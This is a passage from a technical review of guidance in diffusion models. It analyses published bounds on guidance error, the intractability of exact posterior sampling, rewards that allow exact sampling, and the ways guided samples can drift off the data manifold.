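They also assume that clean data lie in a subspace of dimension k, so the posterior can vary in at most k independent directions, however large d is. The trace of its covariance may still grow with d, because quadrupling the number of pixels in the same pictures roughly quadruples the squared distance between any two of them. This growth comes from the higher resolution and does not mean there is more uncertainty about the picture.

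### A lower bound on the guidance gap

Lee and Choi compare exact guidance with the gradient of a perfectly trained squared-error network. Their proposition is that, if the reward is not constant, there is a noisy sample x_t at which

guidance gap ≥ c √d / √(1−α_t)

where c is a positive constant that does not depend on d. Taken literally, the last condition needs a family of rewards and data distributions, one for each d, and the proposition doesn't specify one.

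The proof begins with a correct identity. Define

δ = exp J(x_0) / E[exp J | x_t] − J(x_0)

The guidance gap is then the length of E[δ ∇ log p(x_0 | x_t) | x_t]. Next, Lee and Choi take the posterior to be a Gaussian centred on x_t/√α_t with variance (1−α_t)/α_t in every coordinate. The gradient inside the average becomes −ε/√(1−α_t), so that

guidance gap = ‖E[δ ε]‖ / √(1−α_t)

They then say that δ has a positive mean by Jensen's inequality, note that ε has length about √d, and get the bound by choosing x_t so that δ stays well aligned with ε.

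Bayes' rule gives the Gaussian posterior when every point in d-dimensional space is equally likely to be a clean sample. Earlier in the paper, however, Lee and Choi assume that clean data lie in a k-dimensional subspace. Under that assumption, the difference between a clean sample and the posterior mean stays in the subspace, so only k noise coordinates matter and the same reasoning would give √k. For k = 5 and d = 100, that is 2.2 instead of 10.

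The claim about the mean is also wrong, although this error is harmless by itself. The mean of δ is 1 − E[J], and Jensen's inequality does not make it positive. For example, it is −49 when the average return is 50. Adding a constant to the reward changes the mean without changing either gradient, so the sign of the mean cannot matter.

The assumed alignment is what breaks the proof. δ is a single number, while ε is a list of d independent numbers with mean zero. For any fixed direction u of length 1, the component u·ε has variance 1, whatever the dimension. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the average of δ(u·ε) to the standard deviation of δ. Choosing u to point along E[δ ε] gives

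‖E[δ ε]‖ ≤ standard deviation of δ

and the factor √d has gone. The noise vector is long because it has many components, but a single number can't be strongly correlated with all of them at once. To reach c√d, the standard deviation of δ would itself have to grow like √d, and a non-constant reward need not make it do so. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, as when a planner scores success as 1 and failure as 0, δ varies by at most 0.72 and its standard deviation is at most 0.36. Under the posterior in Lee and Choi's own proof, the guidance gap then never exceeds 0.36/√(1−α_t), in any number of dimensions.

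The linear reward J = a·x_0 is a counterexample to the proposition. The reward isn't constant, but with the same posterior, exact guidance and squared-error guidance both equal a/√α_t at every noisy sample, so the gap between them is zero.

With other posteriors, the gap can be of order √d at some noisy samples, but a sampler may almost never visit those samples. Suppose there are only two clean samples, equally likely, one with every coordinate +1 and reward 1, the other with every coordinate −1 and reward −1. At a noisy sample halfway between them, exact guidance shifts each coordinate of the denoised estimate by tanh 1, or 0.76, and squared-error guidance shifts it by 1. The gap is therefore 0.24√d × √α_t/(1−α_t).

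For d = 100 and α_t = 0.5, the gap is about 3.4, but at that level the noise would have to reach ten standard deviations to move either point to the halfway plane. Samples commonly reach that plane only when α_t is around 1/d, or 0.01, where one standard deviation is enough. The gap is then only about 0.24, because the small α_t cancels √d.

### When the error does grow like √d

Suppose the reward is a sum of separate terms, one for each coordinate, and the coordinates are independent in the posterior. Then log E[exp J] is also a sum over coordinates, so each coordinate has its own guidance error and the squared errors add. If each error is g, the total error is g√d, as in the Gaussian example.

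The error therefore does grow like √d for nonlinear rewards in which every added coordinate brings a gradient, and an error, of similar size. The length of the reward's gradient then grows like √d too. Normalising the reward differently can remove this growth. Dividing the quadratic reward by d, which turns a summed squared error into a mean squared error, reduces the overshoot at d = 100 from 26 times to 1.25 times. At d = 400 the overshoot is 1.06 times, and the length of the error has fallen from 1.0 to 0.15.

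Lee and Choi infer from their proposition that long planning horizons make the problem worse. But their definition of the reward discounts step t by a factor γ^t, which can limit how much the gradient grows with the horizon. If γ = 0.99 and every step contributes a gradient of equal length in its own coordinates before discounting, the total gradient of an endless plan is only about seven times as long as a single step's. A plan of 100 steps already reaches 93 percent of that length. Without discounting, the length would grow with the square root of the horizon.

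Even where the error grows like √d, so does the score. For data on a flat manifold the score has length √((d−k)/(1−α_t)), which is 13.8 for d = 100, k = 5 and α_t = 0.5. Lee and Choi's bound at that point is 14.1c. The ratio of the bound to the score's length stays close to c at every noise level when d is much larger than k, so the proposition, if true, would describe a constant relative error. An error that is 1 percent of the score for a short plan would also be about 1 percent for a large image. The random noise that each sampling step adds also has a length proportional to √d.

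Both papers infer from a large error that samples leave the manifold, but neither proves this step. Their bounds apply only to the size of the error, which doesn't determine whether the error points along the manifold or away from it.

### Accurate classifiers with wrong gradients

Sahu and colleagues make the ripple argument in the previous section exact. They start from the correct probability p(y | x) and multiply it by 1 + A sin(n x_1) wherever the label is sufficiently uncertain, then rescale the other labels so the total remains one. The log probability changes by at most about A, but its slope changes by up to about nA. Setting A = 1/n makes the error in the probabilities vanish as n grows, while the error in the slope stays the same. With A = 1/√n, the probabilities still converge, but the mean squared guidance error grows in proportion to n.

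They checked this on 50-dimensional Gaussian data with two labels, where label 1 had probability 0.5 + 0.3 tanh x_1, and they applied the ripple wherever that probability was below 0.7. With A = 1/n, raising n from 10 to 1,000 cut the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between true and predicted labels from about 2 × 10⁻³ to 2 × 10⁻⁷, while the mean squared guidance error stayed near 0.343. A squared cosine averages one half, and about 68 percent of label-1 samples fall in the rippled region, so the expected error is about 0.34.

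With A = 1/√n, the mean squared error rose from about 4 to about 300. Sahu and colleagues report that the divergence fell from 2 × 10⁻² to 2 × 10⁻³ over the same range, although a ripple of that size implies about 2 × 10⁻⁴ at the end. The conclusion is the same with either figure, because the divergence falls while the error rises.

Their positive theorem rules out such ripples. It requires bounded data, a label with positive probability, and a classifier whose first and second derivatives obey limits of the same kind as those of the true noisy label probabilities. If the average KL divergence is then at most ε² (ε is now a number measuring the classifier's error, not the noise vector), the guidance error satisfies

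E‖guidance error‖² ≤ C ε (d + logarithmic terms) / ((1−α_t) P(y))

where P(y) is the probability of the label, C is a numerical constant, and the average runs over noisy samples of class y.

To see where dε comes from, let u be the difference between the true and predicted log-probabilities. The guidance error is ∇u, and integration by parts gives

E‖∇u‖² = −E[ u (∇ log p(x_t | y)·∇u + Δu) ]

where Δu is the sum of the second derivatives of u. A divergence of ε² keeps u to about ε/P(y) on average. Smoothness keeps the bracket to about d/(1−α_t), except at rare samples that add only logarithmic terms. The product is the bound.

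Ignoring constants, logarithms and P(y), the guidance error has length √(dε/(1−α_t)) and the score has length √(d/(1−α_t)), so dimension cancels here as well and the relative error is √ε. This error falls slowly with training because √ε is the fourth root of the divergence, so halving the guaranteed error requires reducing the divergence by a factor of 16. The theorem applies only when ε is at most P(y)/√2, which is a stricter condition for rarer labels. With 1,000 equally common classes, the divergence must be at most 5 × 10⁻⁷.

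Sahu and colleagues prove optimality up to logarithms only for the dependence on ε, although they claim it in the abstract for the full rate dε. Their proof uses labels independent of the data, so that exact guidance is zero, and a classifier whose log-odds are 2ε sin(x_1/√ε). The divergence is then of order ε², and the mean squared guidance error is of order ε. In higher dimensions, the sine term still depends only on the first coordinate, so the lower bound remains ε rather than dε.

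Raising the ripple's frequency to a small multiple of √(d/ε) appears to close the gap, because it leaves the divergence at order ε² but raises the mean squared guidance error to order dε. The second derivative is then of order d, which the theorem's conditions allow if the data fill a cube whose sides do not shrink as d grows. The abstract's claim therefore seems right, but only because the theorem allows classifiers to get rougher in higher dimensions.

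In an easier test, Sahu and colleagues fitted a two-component Gaussian mixture to 50-dimensional data drawn from such a mixture. As the number of training samples rose from 200 to 5,000, the divergence and the guidance error fell together.

Sahu and colleagues also trained two neural classifiers on noisy handwritten digits from MNIST, using the same architecture but smooth activation functions in one and kinked ones in the other. Accuracy was 86.7 percent for the smooth classifier and 86.1 percent for the kinked one, and their cross-entropy losses were 0.4013 and 0.4018. The smooth classifier had smaller gradients and second derivatives, and a separate classifier recognised more of the digits generated with its guidance as the intended ones. This result supports choosing smooth classifiers, but it does not test the theorem's rate, because nobody knows the exact guidance for real digits. They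 also warn that typical deep classifiers may not meet the paper's probabilistic smoothness conditions.

Their bound on the finished samples weakens quickly as the guidance scale ω rises, because it multiplies the total squared guidance error by ω²/P(y)^ω. For a label with probability 0.1, that factor is 10 at ω = 1 and 9,000 at ω = 3. The bound compares the sampler with an ideal sampler that uses the same scaled gradient, so it leaves out the error that scaling itself introduces.

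### Why fast algorithms can't always compute exact guidance

A better classifier or longer training can't always fix guidance. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) explains why, assuming that one-way functions exist. These are functions that a computer can evaluate quickly but cannot invert quickly on typical outputs. Most of cryptography depends on the same assumption.

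Let f be such a function, and let each clean sample consist of a random string of bits s followed by f(s). Generating data is easy, since it only requires drawing s and computing f(s). If a measurement reveals the second part, a sample from the posterior must contain a string that f maps to the measured value, so anyone who could draw one quickly could invert f.

The scores of such data might also be hard to compute, so this isn't yet a statement about diffusion models. At intermediate noise levels many strings blur together, and a network would have to average over all of them. Gupta and colleagues avoid this by encoding each bit of f(s) in a Gaussian number rounded to a fine grid. For one of the two bit values, they shift the grid by half a space. Heavy noise erases the grid, so the numbers look like independent Gaussians. When the noise is light, the strings stay well separated and the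 nearest one determines the score. Gupta and colleagues prove that a network of polynomial size can approximate the score at every noise level, so unguided sampling is fast.

Accurate posterior sampling then takes more than polynomial time when the number of measurements m is between d^0.01 and d/2 and the measurement noise is of order 1/log² d. This holds even if the output only has to match a true posterior sample to within a distance of 0.1, with probability 0.9, for 90 percent of measurements. If some one-way functions take exponential time to invert, posterior sampling takes time exponential in m. Rejection sampling, which draws unguided samples until one fits the measurement, takes only slightly longer, so under this assumption no method can do much better in general.

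The theorem implies that no polynomial-time algorithm can compute exact guidance for these data. If one could, adding the guidance to the score would give the score of the noisy posterior, and the ordinary reverse process would then produce posterior samples in polynomial time, which the theorem rules out. Training a guide on noisy samples does not avoid this limit, because polynomial-time training followed by polynomial-time sampling is itself a polynomial-time algorithm. Methods that run many weighted samples in parallel become exact as the number of samples grows, but Gupta and colleagues show that for these data they would need more than polynomially many.

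On these data, a fast method must also fail visibly. An output that matched the measurement and lay close to real data would reveal a valid s, so nearly every output must either miss the measurement or pair a string with the wrong value of f, which no real sample does. Cryptographic data are a worst case, and the theorem doesn't show that photographs or robot plans are equally hard.

### Rewards that allow exact sampling

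Work from 2026 asks which rewards escape this difficulty. For a linear reward J = a·x_0, exact guidance costs only one more network evaluation. The posterior depends on x_t through the factor exp(√α_t x_t·x_0/(1−α_t)), so multiplying it by exp(a·x_0) has the same effect as moving x_t to x_t + (1−α_t)a/√α_t. Writing D(x_t) for the denoised estimate,

exact guidance = √α_t/(1−α_t) · ( D(x_t + (1−α_t)a/√α_t) − D(x_t) )

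DPS replaces this difference with a linear extrapolation from the slope of D at x_t, which is why it overshot fivefold in the earlier example with two possible values.

*The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) uses samplers for linear rewards to handle any convex reward that depends on x_0 only through k linear combinations of its coordinates. The algorithm covers the k-dimensional space with a fine set of points and takes the tangent plane to the reward at each. A smooth maximum of these planes, raised slightly, gives an upper bound close to the reward. The exponential of this bound is a sum of exponentials of linear functions, so the algorithm can pick one plane at random, with suitable weights, and sample with the corresponding linear reward. It then accepts or rejects the sample to correct for the difference between the bound and the true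 reward.

The number of planes is at most (1 + 4ΛR)^k, where Λ limits the slope of the reward and R is the radius of the region covered. For ΛR = 5, that is 441 planes when k = 2 and about 17 trillion when k = 10. The running time is polynomial in d, so image size alone is not an obstacle, but the method becomes impractical when the reward depends on many features.

Concave rewards are much harder. An earlier paper by the same three authors, *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (2026), proves that sampling is intractable even for a negative quadratic that depends on a single linear combination of the coordinates. A fast sampler, even an approximate one, would give fast randomised algorithms for every problem in the class NP, which few computer scientists believe possible.

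The old puzzle of splitting a list of d whole numbers into two groups with equal sums shows how one direction can be enough. Let each coordinate of x_0 be +1 or −1 at random, which makes the scores trivial to compute, and let v be the list of numbers. Set J = −d(v·x_0)². A valid split has reward 0, and every other assignment has reward −d or lower. All the invalid assignments together therefore have at most (2/e)^d times the weight of one valid split, which is 0.2 percent for d = 20. Sampling from the reweighted distribution solves the puzzle whenever a solution exists. (The hard instances need numbers with many digits, and so an extremely steep reward.)

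The losses used in inverse problems are negative quadratics of this kind. This doesn't contradict Gupta and colleagues' finding that rejection sampling is fast when there are few measurements, because they consider moderately noisy measurements of real samples, while a reward can be highest for outcomes that unguided sampling would almost never produce.

Moitra and colleagues also examine an alternative to the target that reweights the data by exp J. They draw an unguided sample x and move it to the point x′ that maximises J(x′) minus a penalty on the squared distance from x to x′. The resulting distribution achieves the best trade-off between reward and Wasserstein distance, which measures how far samples have to move. For concave rewards, finding x′ is a convex optimisation problem.

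| Reward | Reweighting by exp J | Moving samples |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Fast | Fast |
| Convex, depends on k combinations | Exponential in k, polynomial in d | Exponential in k, polynomial in d |
| Negative quadratic in one combination | Intractable in general | Fast |
| Convex quadratic in many combinations | Intractable in general | Intractable for a fixed limit on distance |

The faster target no longer prevents implausible samples, even when the algorithm samples from it correctly. In Moitra and colleagues' one-dimensional illustration, the data form two equal clusters at −2 and +2, each with standard deviation 0.7, and the reward is highest at +2. Reweighting leaves about 11 percent of the samples in the lower cluster, which shifts only to about −1.5. Moving the samples instead sends each point y to 1 + y/2, which centres the lower cluster on 0. Half of all samples then lie around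 0, almost three standard deviations from the centre of either original cluster.

All these positive results assume an exact score. A trained network is accurate on average over ordinary noisy data, but *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* warns that a guided sampler may follow very different paths. For example, the formula for linear rewards needs an extra network evaluation. At the start of sampling on Ho and colleagues' schedule, α_t is about 0.00004, and the point evaluated is about 158‖a‖ away from x_t. Noisy samples in 100 dimensions have length about 10, so even for a reward with ‖a‖ = 1, the network must be accurate far outside the region where it was trained.

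## How a guidance error moves a sample off the manifold

A large guidance error doesn't necessarily leave the final sample off the manifold, because the score pulls a stray sample back at every step. It does so only if the error has a component pointing away from the manifold, and that component either becomes stronger than this pull or moves the sample to a region where the pull fails. When the data lie on a flat subspace, the usual approximations don't create such a component.

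Calculations without a named source again follow from the definitions already given.

### The pull of the score

For data spread uniformly over a flat subspace, the score is −n/(1−α_t), where n is the component of x_t normal to the subspace. For any other distribution on the subspace, the score has the same normal component, because the denoised estimate is an average of points in the subspace. This component points back toward the subspace and, for a given n, grows as the noise falls. It is twice as long as n at α_t = 0.5 and 10,000 times as long at the last noise level of Ho and colleagues' schedule, where 1−α_t = 0.0001.

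Now let guidance add a constant normal push g. The push and the pull cancel at the displacement

n = (1−α_t) g

which goes to zero with the noise. The noise keeps falling during sampling, so the sample lags behind this balance point. In the limit of small steps, its average displacement late in sampling is about ln(4/(1−α_t)) times larger, or 0.001g at the last noise level. The final step then removes all of that displacement and adds its own push, which leaves exactly 0.0001g (up to a rounding factor).

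A push normal to the manifold would therefore need a length of 10,000 to move the finished sample by 1. In a colour image with values between −1 and 1, a displacement of 1 spread evenly over all the values changes each by about 0.002.

A push that grows like 1/(1−α_t) grows as fast as the pull back toward the manifold. Guidance equals √α_t/(1−α_t) times a shift of the denoised estimate, so such a push corresponds to a shift whose component normal to the manifold does not shrink as the noise falls. The last sampling step places the sample at the guided denoised estimate, so the sample ends on the manifold exactly when that estimate lies on it.

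### Why approximate guidance stays in a flat subspace

Exact guidance has no normal component on flat data, and the covariance formulas derived earlier show that the same is true of the usual approximations. Write m for the denoised estimate. Every clean sample x_0 that could lie behind x_t is in the subspace, and so is m, so the difference x_0 − m has no normal part. The squared-error guide's shift is an average of such differences weighted by the reward, and the DPS shift is also an average of them:

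Σ∇J = E[(x_0 − m) ((x_0 − m)·∇J) | x_t]

Here Σ removes the part of ∇J normal to the subspace, whatever direction ∇J points. DPS may overshoot by a factor of 26, as in the Gaussian example, but only along the subspace. The approximations change which data the sampler produces, and how often, but they don't move samples off the subspace. This holds only if the denoiser is exact, for DPS, or the network is perfectly trained, for the squared-error guide.

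Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2024) prove the DPS case in *Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models* for a loss (y − a·E[x_0 | x_t])², where y is a target value and a is any vector. They note that earlier papers had claimed this property without a formal proof. They also examine naive guidance, which adds a directly to each step. They state that if a is normal to the subspace and its coefficient stays above b_0, the average displacement exceeds 0.08 b_0 a.

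That displacement refers to a time when noise of variance 0.63 remains, so it doesn't establish that finished samples leave the subspace. In a reverse process that matches the noise schedule, the exact score would remove the displacement later, as long as the coefficient stays bounded. (The reverse equation printed in the paper leaves out the rate at which the noise changes. With the proposition's schedule, the pull is then too weak to remove all of the displacement.)

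Guo and colleagues' simulation gives better evidence against naive gradients, because it uses a trained score network. The data filled a 16-dimensional subspace of a 64-dimensional space, and they measured the ratio of the length of each sample's component normal to the subspace to the length of its component along it. Naive guidance produced a much larger ratio than guidance through the denoised estimate. Both ratios rose when they retrained the score network on its own guided samples, and naive guidance again did worse.

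A sample can stay in the subspace and still be unrealistic, because data may fill only part of it. Cao, Wu and Chandramoorthy (2026) prove in *On the Robustness of Distribution Support under Diffusion Guidance* that guidance towards a class avoids this problem when the scores are exact and the classes occupy separate convex regions. The distance between the sample and the target class's region then goes to zero for any starting point and any guidance scale of at least 1, under both DDIM and the standard random sampler.

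The reason is a balance of forces. Let m_c be the denoised estimate for class c, P_c the probability of that class given x_t, and z the sample divided by √α_t. Up to a common factor that grows like 1/(1−α_t), the sample moves in the direction

ω (m_target − z) − (ω − 1) Σ_c P_c (m_c − z)

where Σ_c is a sum over classes. Raising ω strengthens the pull towards the target, but it also strengthens the push away from the average of all classes, including the target. Near the target class, P_target is close to 1 and the two terms combine to m_target − z, with no ω left. Convexity matters because it keeps each class average inside its own region.

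A scale above 1 makes guidance inexact, so the theorem is direct evidence that inexact guidance need not produce off-manifold samples. The theorem assumes regions with interior points, and a thin manifold has none in the full space. But on a flat subspace, the coordinates along the subspace evolve independently of those perpendicular to it, so the theorem still applies within the subspace. The proved rate is slow, guaranteeing near the end of sampling only that the distance halves each time the noise variance falls by a factor of about 256.

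The guarantee also does not ensure that each sample improves. Li and Jiao (2025) prove in *Provable Efficiency of Guidance in Diffusion Models for General Data Distribution* that guidance with exact scores lowers the average of 1/P(class), but in tests with ImageNet classes, some samples became less recognisable to a classifier.

### Normal gradients from trained guides

A perfectly trained guide for noisy samples is constant in every normal direction, because the normal part of x_t is pure noise and carries no information about x_0. A real network has to learn this from data that vary very little in those directions. If its output wrongly has slope b in a normal direction, the typical error in the output is b√(1−α_t). At 1−α_t = 0.0001, a slope of 10 changes the output by about 0.1, which may barely affect the training loss.

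For a fixed output error, this false slope can grow like 1/√(1−α_t), but the score's pull grows faster, so the displacement still vanishes. Short ripples like those Sahu and colleagues construct can be steeper. Even so, if the network's slopes stay below a fixed limit and the score is exact, the network cannot keep the sample off the manifold at the end of sampling.

Guides trained on clean data have no such limit from training. Clean data do not vary in the normal directions at all, so nothing constrains the slope there. DPS relies on the derivative of the denoised estimate to remove the normal gradient. On flat data that derivative is zero in the normal directions because two terms cancel:

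(1/√α_t) · (1 − (1−α_t) · 1/(1−α_t)) = 0

The second term comes from the slope of the score. If the network gets that slope wrong by 1 percent, about 1 percent of the component of the guide's gradient normal to the manifold remains. Naive guidance skips the derivative, so all of that component remains.

Even an unfiltered gradient displaces the sample little if the sampler multiplies it by β_t, as the theory requires. An implementation that adds the gradient with a fixed coefficient loses this protection, because the last push is as large as the earlier ones. Errors normal to the manifold can also do damage mid-sampling by moving x_t to where the network's score is no longer accurate.

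### Score errors away from the noisy shells

Chung and colleagues suspected that a network's score is unreliable away from the noisy shells. *What does guidance do?* constructs a one-dimensional example in which such an error traps guided samples. One class is uniform on the interval from 1 to 2, and the other on the interval from −2 to −1. Strong guidance towards the positive class first carries the sample past 2, and an exact score later brings it back. The proof replaces both the class score and the overall score by −x beyond some point R. In the paper's notation, where the guidance scale is 1 + w, the sampler's velocity there becomes

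x + (w + 1)(−x) − w(−x) = 0

so a sample that reaches R stops moving and never returns.

The change has almost no effect on the training loss. For R = 7, for example, at most one noisy training sample in about 3.5 million lies in the altered region. The theorem sets R = ln(w)/32, and a sample ends there with probability at least 1 − e^(−w/8). But the construction needs R to be at least 2, so w must exceed 10²⁷. The theorem shows that a tiny average error is enough in principle to move a sample off the manifold, but with these constants it doesn't cover the scales that people use.

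Some of the paper's experiments show the same outward swing at ordinary scales. In a two-dimensional version and on handwritten digits, strongly guided samples overshot the target class and then came back. The best-looking results came from w = 3, the largest tested value without a clear overshoot. On ImageNet, the measured paths did not turn back even at a scale of 25, although more pixel values fell outside the valid range. The direction used to measure those paths was noisy, so this test neither confirms the mechanism nor rules it out.

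The same difference between average and worst-case error limits Cao and colleagues' guarantee. The guarantee holds if the score error is small everywhere, but they could not extend it to an error that is small only on average over the forward process, because guided samples do not follow that process.

A hidden error can matter even if the sample never reaches extreme values. *Guidance-Induced Activation of Score Estimation Errors in Diffusion Models* (Luo, Yao and Li, 2026) describes errors that move samples without changing their overall distribution. For a round two-dimensional Gaussian centred on the origin, for example, the score error could be a slow rotation about the origin. The samples would circle, but their density would stay the same, so the error would be invisible in unguided results. If guidance moved the samples to a cluster centred on (5, 0), the same rotation would carry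 the whole cluster sideways.

Luo and colleagues call this activation. For a class of Gaussian mixtures, they prove that as the guidance scale grows, activated errors eventually account for most of the divergence between sampling with learned scores and with exact ones. They also removed the rotating part of the error from a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They compared the results only visually, and objects seemed to keep their structure better under strong guidance. Activation explains how guidance can make a good score network unreliable, but the activated error may move samples along the manifold as well as away from it.

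### Steps that are too large

The claims so far about exact scores all assume small steps. Cao and colleagues' theorem for practical samplers requires steps below a threshold, and judging by their proof, that threshold may shrink as the guidance scale rises. If it does, a step size that works at one scale can fail at a higher one.

DPS has a worse problem when the sample must fit the measurement almost exactly. Porteous and colleagues find that its guidance strength then scales inversely with the step size. At each step, guidance moves the sample by this strength times the step size, so the step size cancels and smaller steps do not help.

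The published algorithm divides its gradient by the mismatch, so the push has the same length however close the sample is to the constraint. In a one-dimensional example where each step moves the sample by 0.5 towards the constraint, a sample at distance 0.1 jumps to 0.4 on the other side, then back to 0.1, and keeps alternating. Halving the step size doubles the strength, so the oscillation doesn't change. Porteous and colleagues recommend implicit updates, which use the gradient at the end of the step instead of the start. In this example, an implicit update lands on the constraint.

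With an exact denoiser and flat data, these jumps run along the subspace, so instability alone does not take the sample off it. On a curved manifold, a straight step along the tangent can take the sample off. For example, a tangent step of length 0.5 from a circle of radius 1 ends about 0.12 outside the circle. The score can correct this error in later steps, but an error made in the final step remains in the sample.

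Practitioners often avoid the oscillations by turning guidance off before the end. Suppose they stop at level t and the rest of the process is exact. Let r(x_t) be the density of guided samples at that level divided by the density p(x_t) of ordinary noisy data. Unguided denoising draws x_0 from p(x_0 | x_t), so Bayes' rule gives the distribution of finished samples:

p_out(x_0) = p(x_0) E[r(x_t) | x_0]

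Because of the factor p(x_0), no sample can fall outside the data, whatever the earlier guidance did. But r replaces the reward, and averaging r over noise blurs it, so the samples fit the measurement less precisely. Porteous and colleagues describe this as a second bias, in addition to the one DPS already has.

### Denoised estimates from noise-predicting networks

Most diffusion networks predict the noise, as in Ho and colleagues' method, and a training-free guide needs the denoised estimate. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold*, trace off-manifold samples to the conversion between the two. Their time runs the opposite way from the convention used so far. Writing τ for it, a noisy sample is

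z_τ = τ x_0 + (1−τ) ε

so τ = 0 is pure noise and τ = 1 is clean data. A network that predicts ε as ε_θ yields the estimate (z_τ − (1−τ) ε_θ)/τ. Subtracting the true x_0 leaves

error in the estimate = (1−τ)/τ × error in the predicted noise

The factor (1−τ)/τ is 1 at τ = 0.5 and 99 at τ = 0.01. For a network that predicts the velocity x_0 − ε, the factor is 1−τ, and a network that predicts x_0 directly doesn't amplify the error. In the notation used so far, (1−τ)/τ corresponds to √((1−α_t)/α_t), which is about 158 when sampling starts under Ho and colleagues' schedule. An error of 0.01 in each noise value then becomes an error of 1.58 in each pixel, where pixels range from −1 to 1.

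An unguided sampler avoids this amplification because it uses the predicted noise directly. The large factor enters only when a guide takes the denoised estimate as its input.

A perfect noise predictor and a perfect clean-image predictor give the same denoised estimate, so the ranking of the three targets holds only if their training errors before amplification are similar in size, or if the noise predictor's error is larger. For the second case, Lee and Lee cite earlier work in which noise-prediction errors grow like √d and clean-data errors like √k.

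Their second proposition adds up the errors over a guided run that starts at time τ_0. For noise prediction, the bound contains the term −ln τ_0, which comes from the integral

∫ (1−τ)/τ dτ from τ_0 to 1 = −ln τ_0 − (1−τ_0)

For clean-data prediction, the bound stays of order 1−τ_0. The logarithm diverges slowly as τ_0 goes to zero, with the integral rising from 3.6 at τ_0 = 0.01 to 5.9 at τ_0 = 0.001. The integral is part of an upper bound on how far the path moves, so a large value doesn't show that the path leaves the manifold.

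Lee and Lee argue that amplified guidance errors move samples off the manifold because the amplification is strongest when the score's pull is weakest. However, early displacements also have the most time to shrink. When the data manifold is flat and the score is exact, the average normal displacement shrinks in proportion to (1−α_t)/√α_t, which removes 99.9 percent of it between α_t = 0.01 and α_t = 0.99. An amplified early error therefore lasts only if something else sustains it, such as a score that is inaccurate away from the shells. Lee and Lee's experiments do show samples leaving the manifold more often with noise predictors, but they used trained networks, whose scores may be inaccurate in this way.

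### Curved and disconnected data

Real data manifolds are curved, so even exact guidance can have a component normal to the manifold. On a circle, for example, giving more weight to one end of an arc moves the average of its points both along the circle and towards it. A rule that removed every normal component would also remove some correct guidance.

With a good sampler, curvature alone still does not move samples off the manifold. For the random sampler, Girsanov's theorem extends a version of the earlier guarantee to data of any shape. If the score is exact, the steps are infinitely small and the guidance has bounded length, the sampler cannot reach any region where unguided sampling has probability zero. On a smooth curve, the denoised estimate misses the curve by an amount roughly proportional to the noise variance, so the resulting guidance normal to the curve stays bounded as the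 noise disappears.

*Manifold-Optimal Guidance* (Jia, Luo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with data on a spiral. Classifier-free guidance moves samples straight from one turn to another, out of the band where the data are dense. Noisy samples belong on their shells rather than on the clean spiral, so leaving the band during sampling is not itself a failure. It becomes one if the network's score is wrong along that path or if too few steps remain for the sample to return.

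Gaps between separate groups of data are more dangerous. Suppose a planner has learned two equally common routes around an obstacle. The coordinate h is a route's position as it passes the obstacle, which fills the space between h = −0.8 and h = 0.8. One route passes at h = +1 and the other at h = −1. The user adds a loss of 50h² to discourage detours, so J = −50h².

Both valid routes have the same reward, −50. Exact guidance is therefore zero, and so is the guidance from a network trained perfectly with squared error. Half the sampled routes should pass on each side.

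DPS gives a different answer because it evaluates the loss at the average route. Let x be the noisy value of h. The denoised estimate is

E[h | x] = tanh(√α_t x/(1−α_t))

which is near zero, inside the obstacle, whenever the sampler has not yet settled on a side. The loss is lowest there. For small x, the two forces are

score ≈ α_t x/(1−α_t)² − x/(1−α_t)

DPS guidance ≈ −100 α_t x/(1−α_t)²

The first term of the score pushes the sample away from the middle and towards one of the routes. DPS guidance pushes back 100 times as strongly, so the middle attracts the sample at every noise level. With an exact score and small enough steps, the denoised estimate typically stays within about 0.07 of zero, and nearly every finished route runs through the obstacle.

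In this case, inexact guidance alone causes the failure. The protection for flat data does not help, because the straight line between the routes contains no data except at its two ends. Girsanov's theorem does not help either, because the posterior stays split between the two routes. Its variance therefore remains close to 1 instead of shrinking with the noise, and the guidance grows like 1/(1−α_t).

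In general, the middle attracts samples when its reward exceeds that of the two routes by more than one half. Near that threshold, the noise can still push samples out to a valid route. In the example the difference is 50, and samples are extremely unlikely to escape before the noise falls far below the level at which practical samplers stop.

However, the guidance in this example becomes too steep for the step size during roughly the last 200 steps of Ho and colleagues' schedule. The resulting jumps may move the sample out of the obstacle by accident, so the calculation does not predict how often a standard planner fails.

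A learned reward model adds further uncertainty. If all its training plans were valid, none went through the obstacle, so its gradient there is an extrapolation. That gradient might push the average route towards one side or keep it in the middle.

The gap can also cause failures without any guide. At low noise, the correct denoised estimate switches from one route to the other over a distance of about 1−α_t. A network that makes this switch too gradually can leave samples between the routes. This may have happened in Lee and Choi's maze test, which had no reward guide.

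### The role of dimension and timing

The score pulls with strength 1/(1−α_t) in each normal direction, whatever the dimension. Samples can also leave the data manifold in several ways that don't require high dimension. The frozen samples in *What does guidance do?* and the two-route example each use one coordinate, and the oscillation of DPS depends on the size of the push relative to the distance to the constraint.

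A small error per coordinate can still matter in high dimensions, because the noisy shells become thin relative to their radius. If guidance adds a push of 0.2 in every normal direction at α_t = 0.5, the balance point shifts by 0.1 per coordinate, while the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.71. With 95 normal directions, the sample's typical distance from the scaled manifold rises from 6.89 to 6.96, or about 0.14 standard deviations of that distance. In a colour image with roughly 196,600 normal directions, it rises from 313.5 to 316.7, or more than six standard deviations.

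The network has almost certainly seen no training sample that far outside the shell, so the same small push that made no practical difference in 100 dimensions now requires it to extrapolate. This links dimension to off-manifold samples more directly than the lower bounds of Yang and colleagues or Lee and Choi do. But the effect requires a consistent normal push in most coordinates, and a network may extrapolate well enough to bring the sample back.

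In the two-route example, dimension affects the result through the reward. If the routes differ at 100 time steps and the planner sums the loss over them, the total difference in loss between the middle and the valid routes is 100 times the difference at one step. A penalty of only 0.005h² per step then reaches the threshold of one half. Averaging the loss over the steps removes this effect.

Early and late steps fail for different reasons. Early in sampling, the denoised estimate averages over many possible results, the conversion from predicted noise to that estimate amplifies errors, and the pull towards the manifold is weak. Later steps can repair a simple displacement, but they can't easily repair a path that has settled in the wrong region, such as between two routes, if the guidance continues to hold it there.

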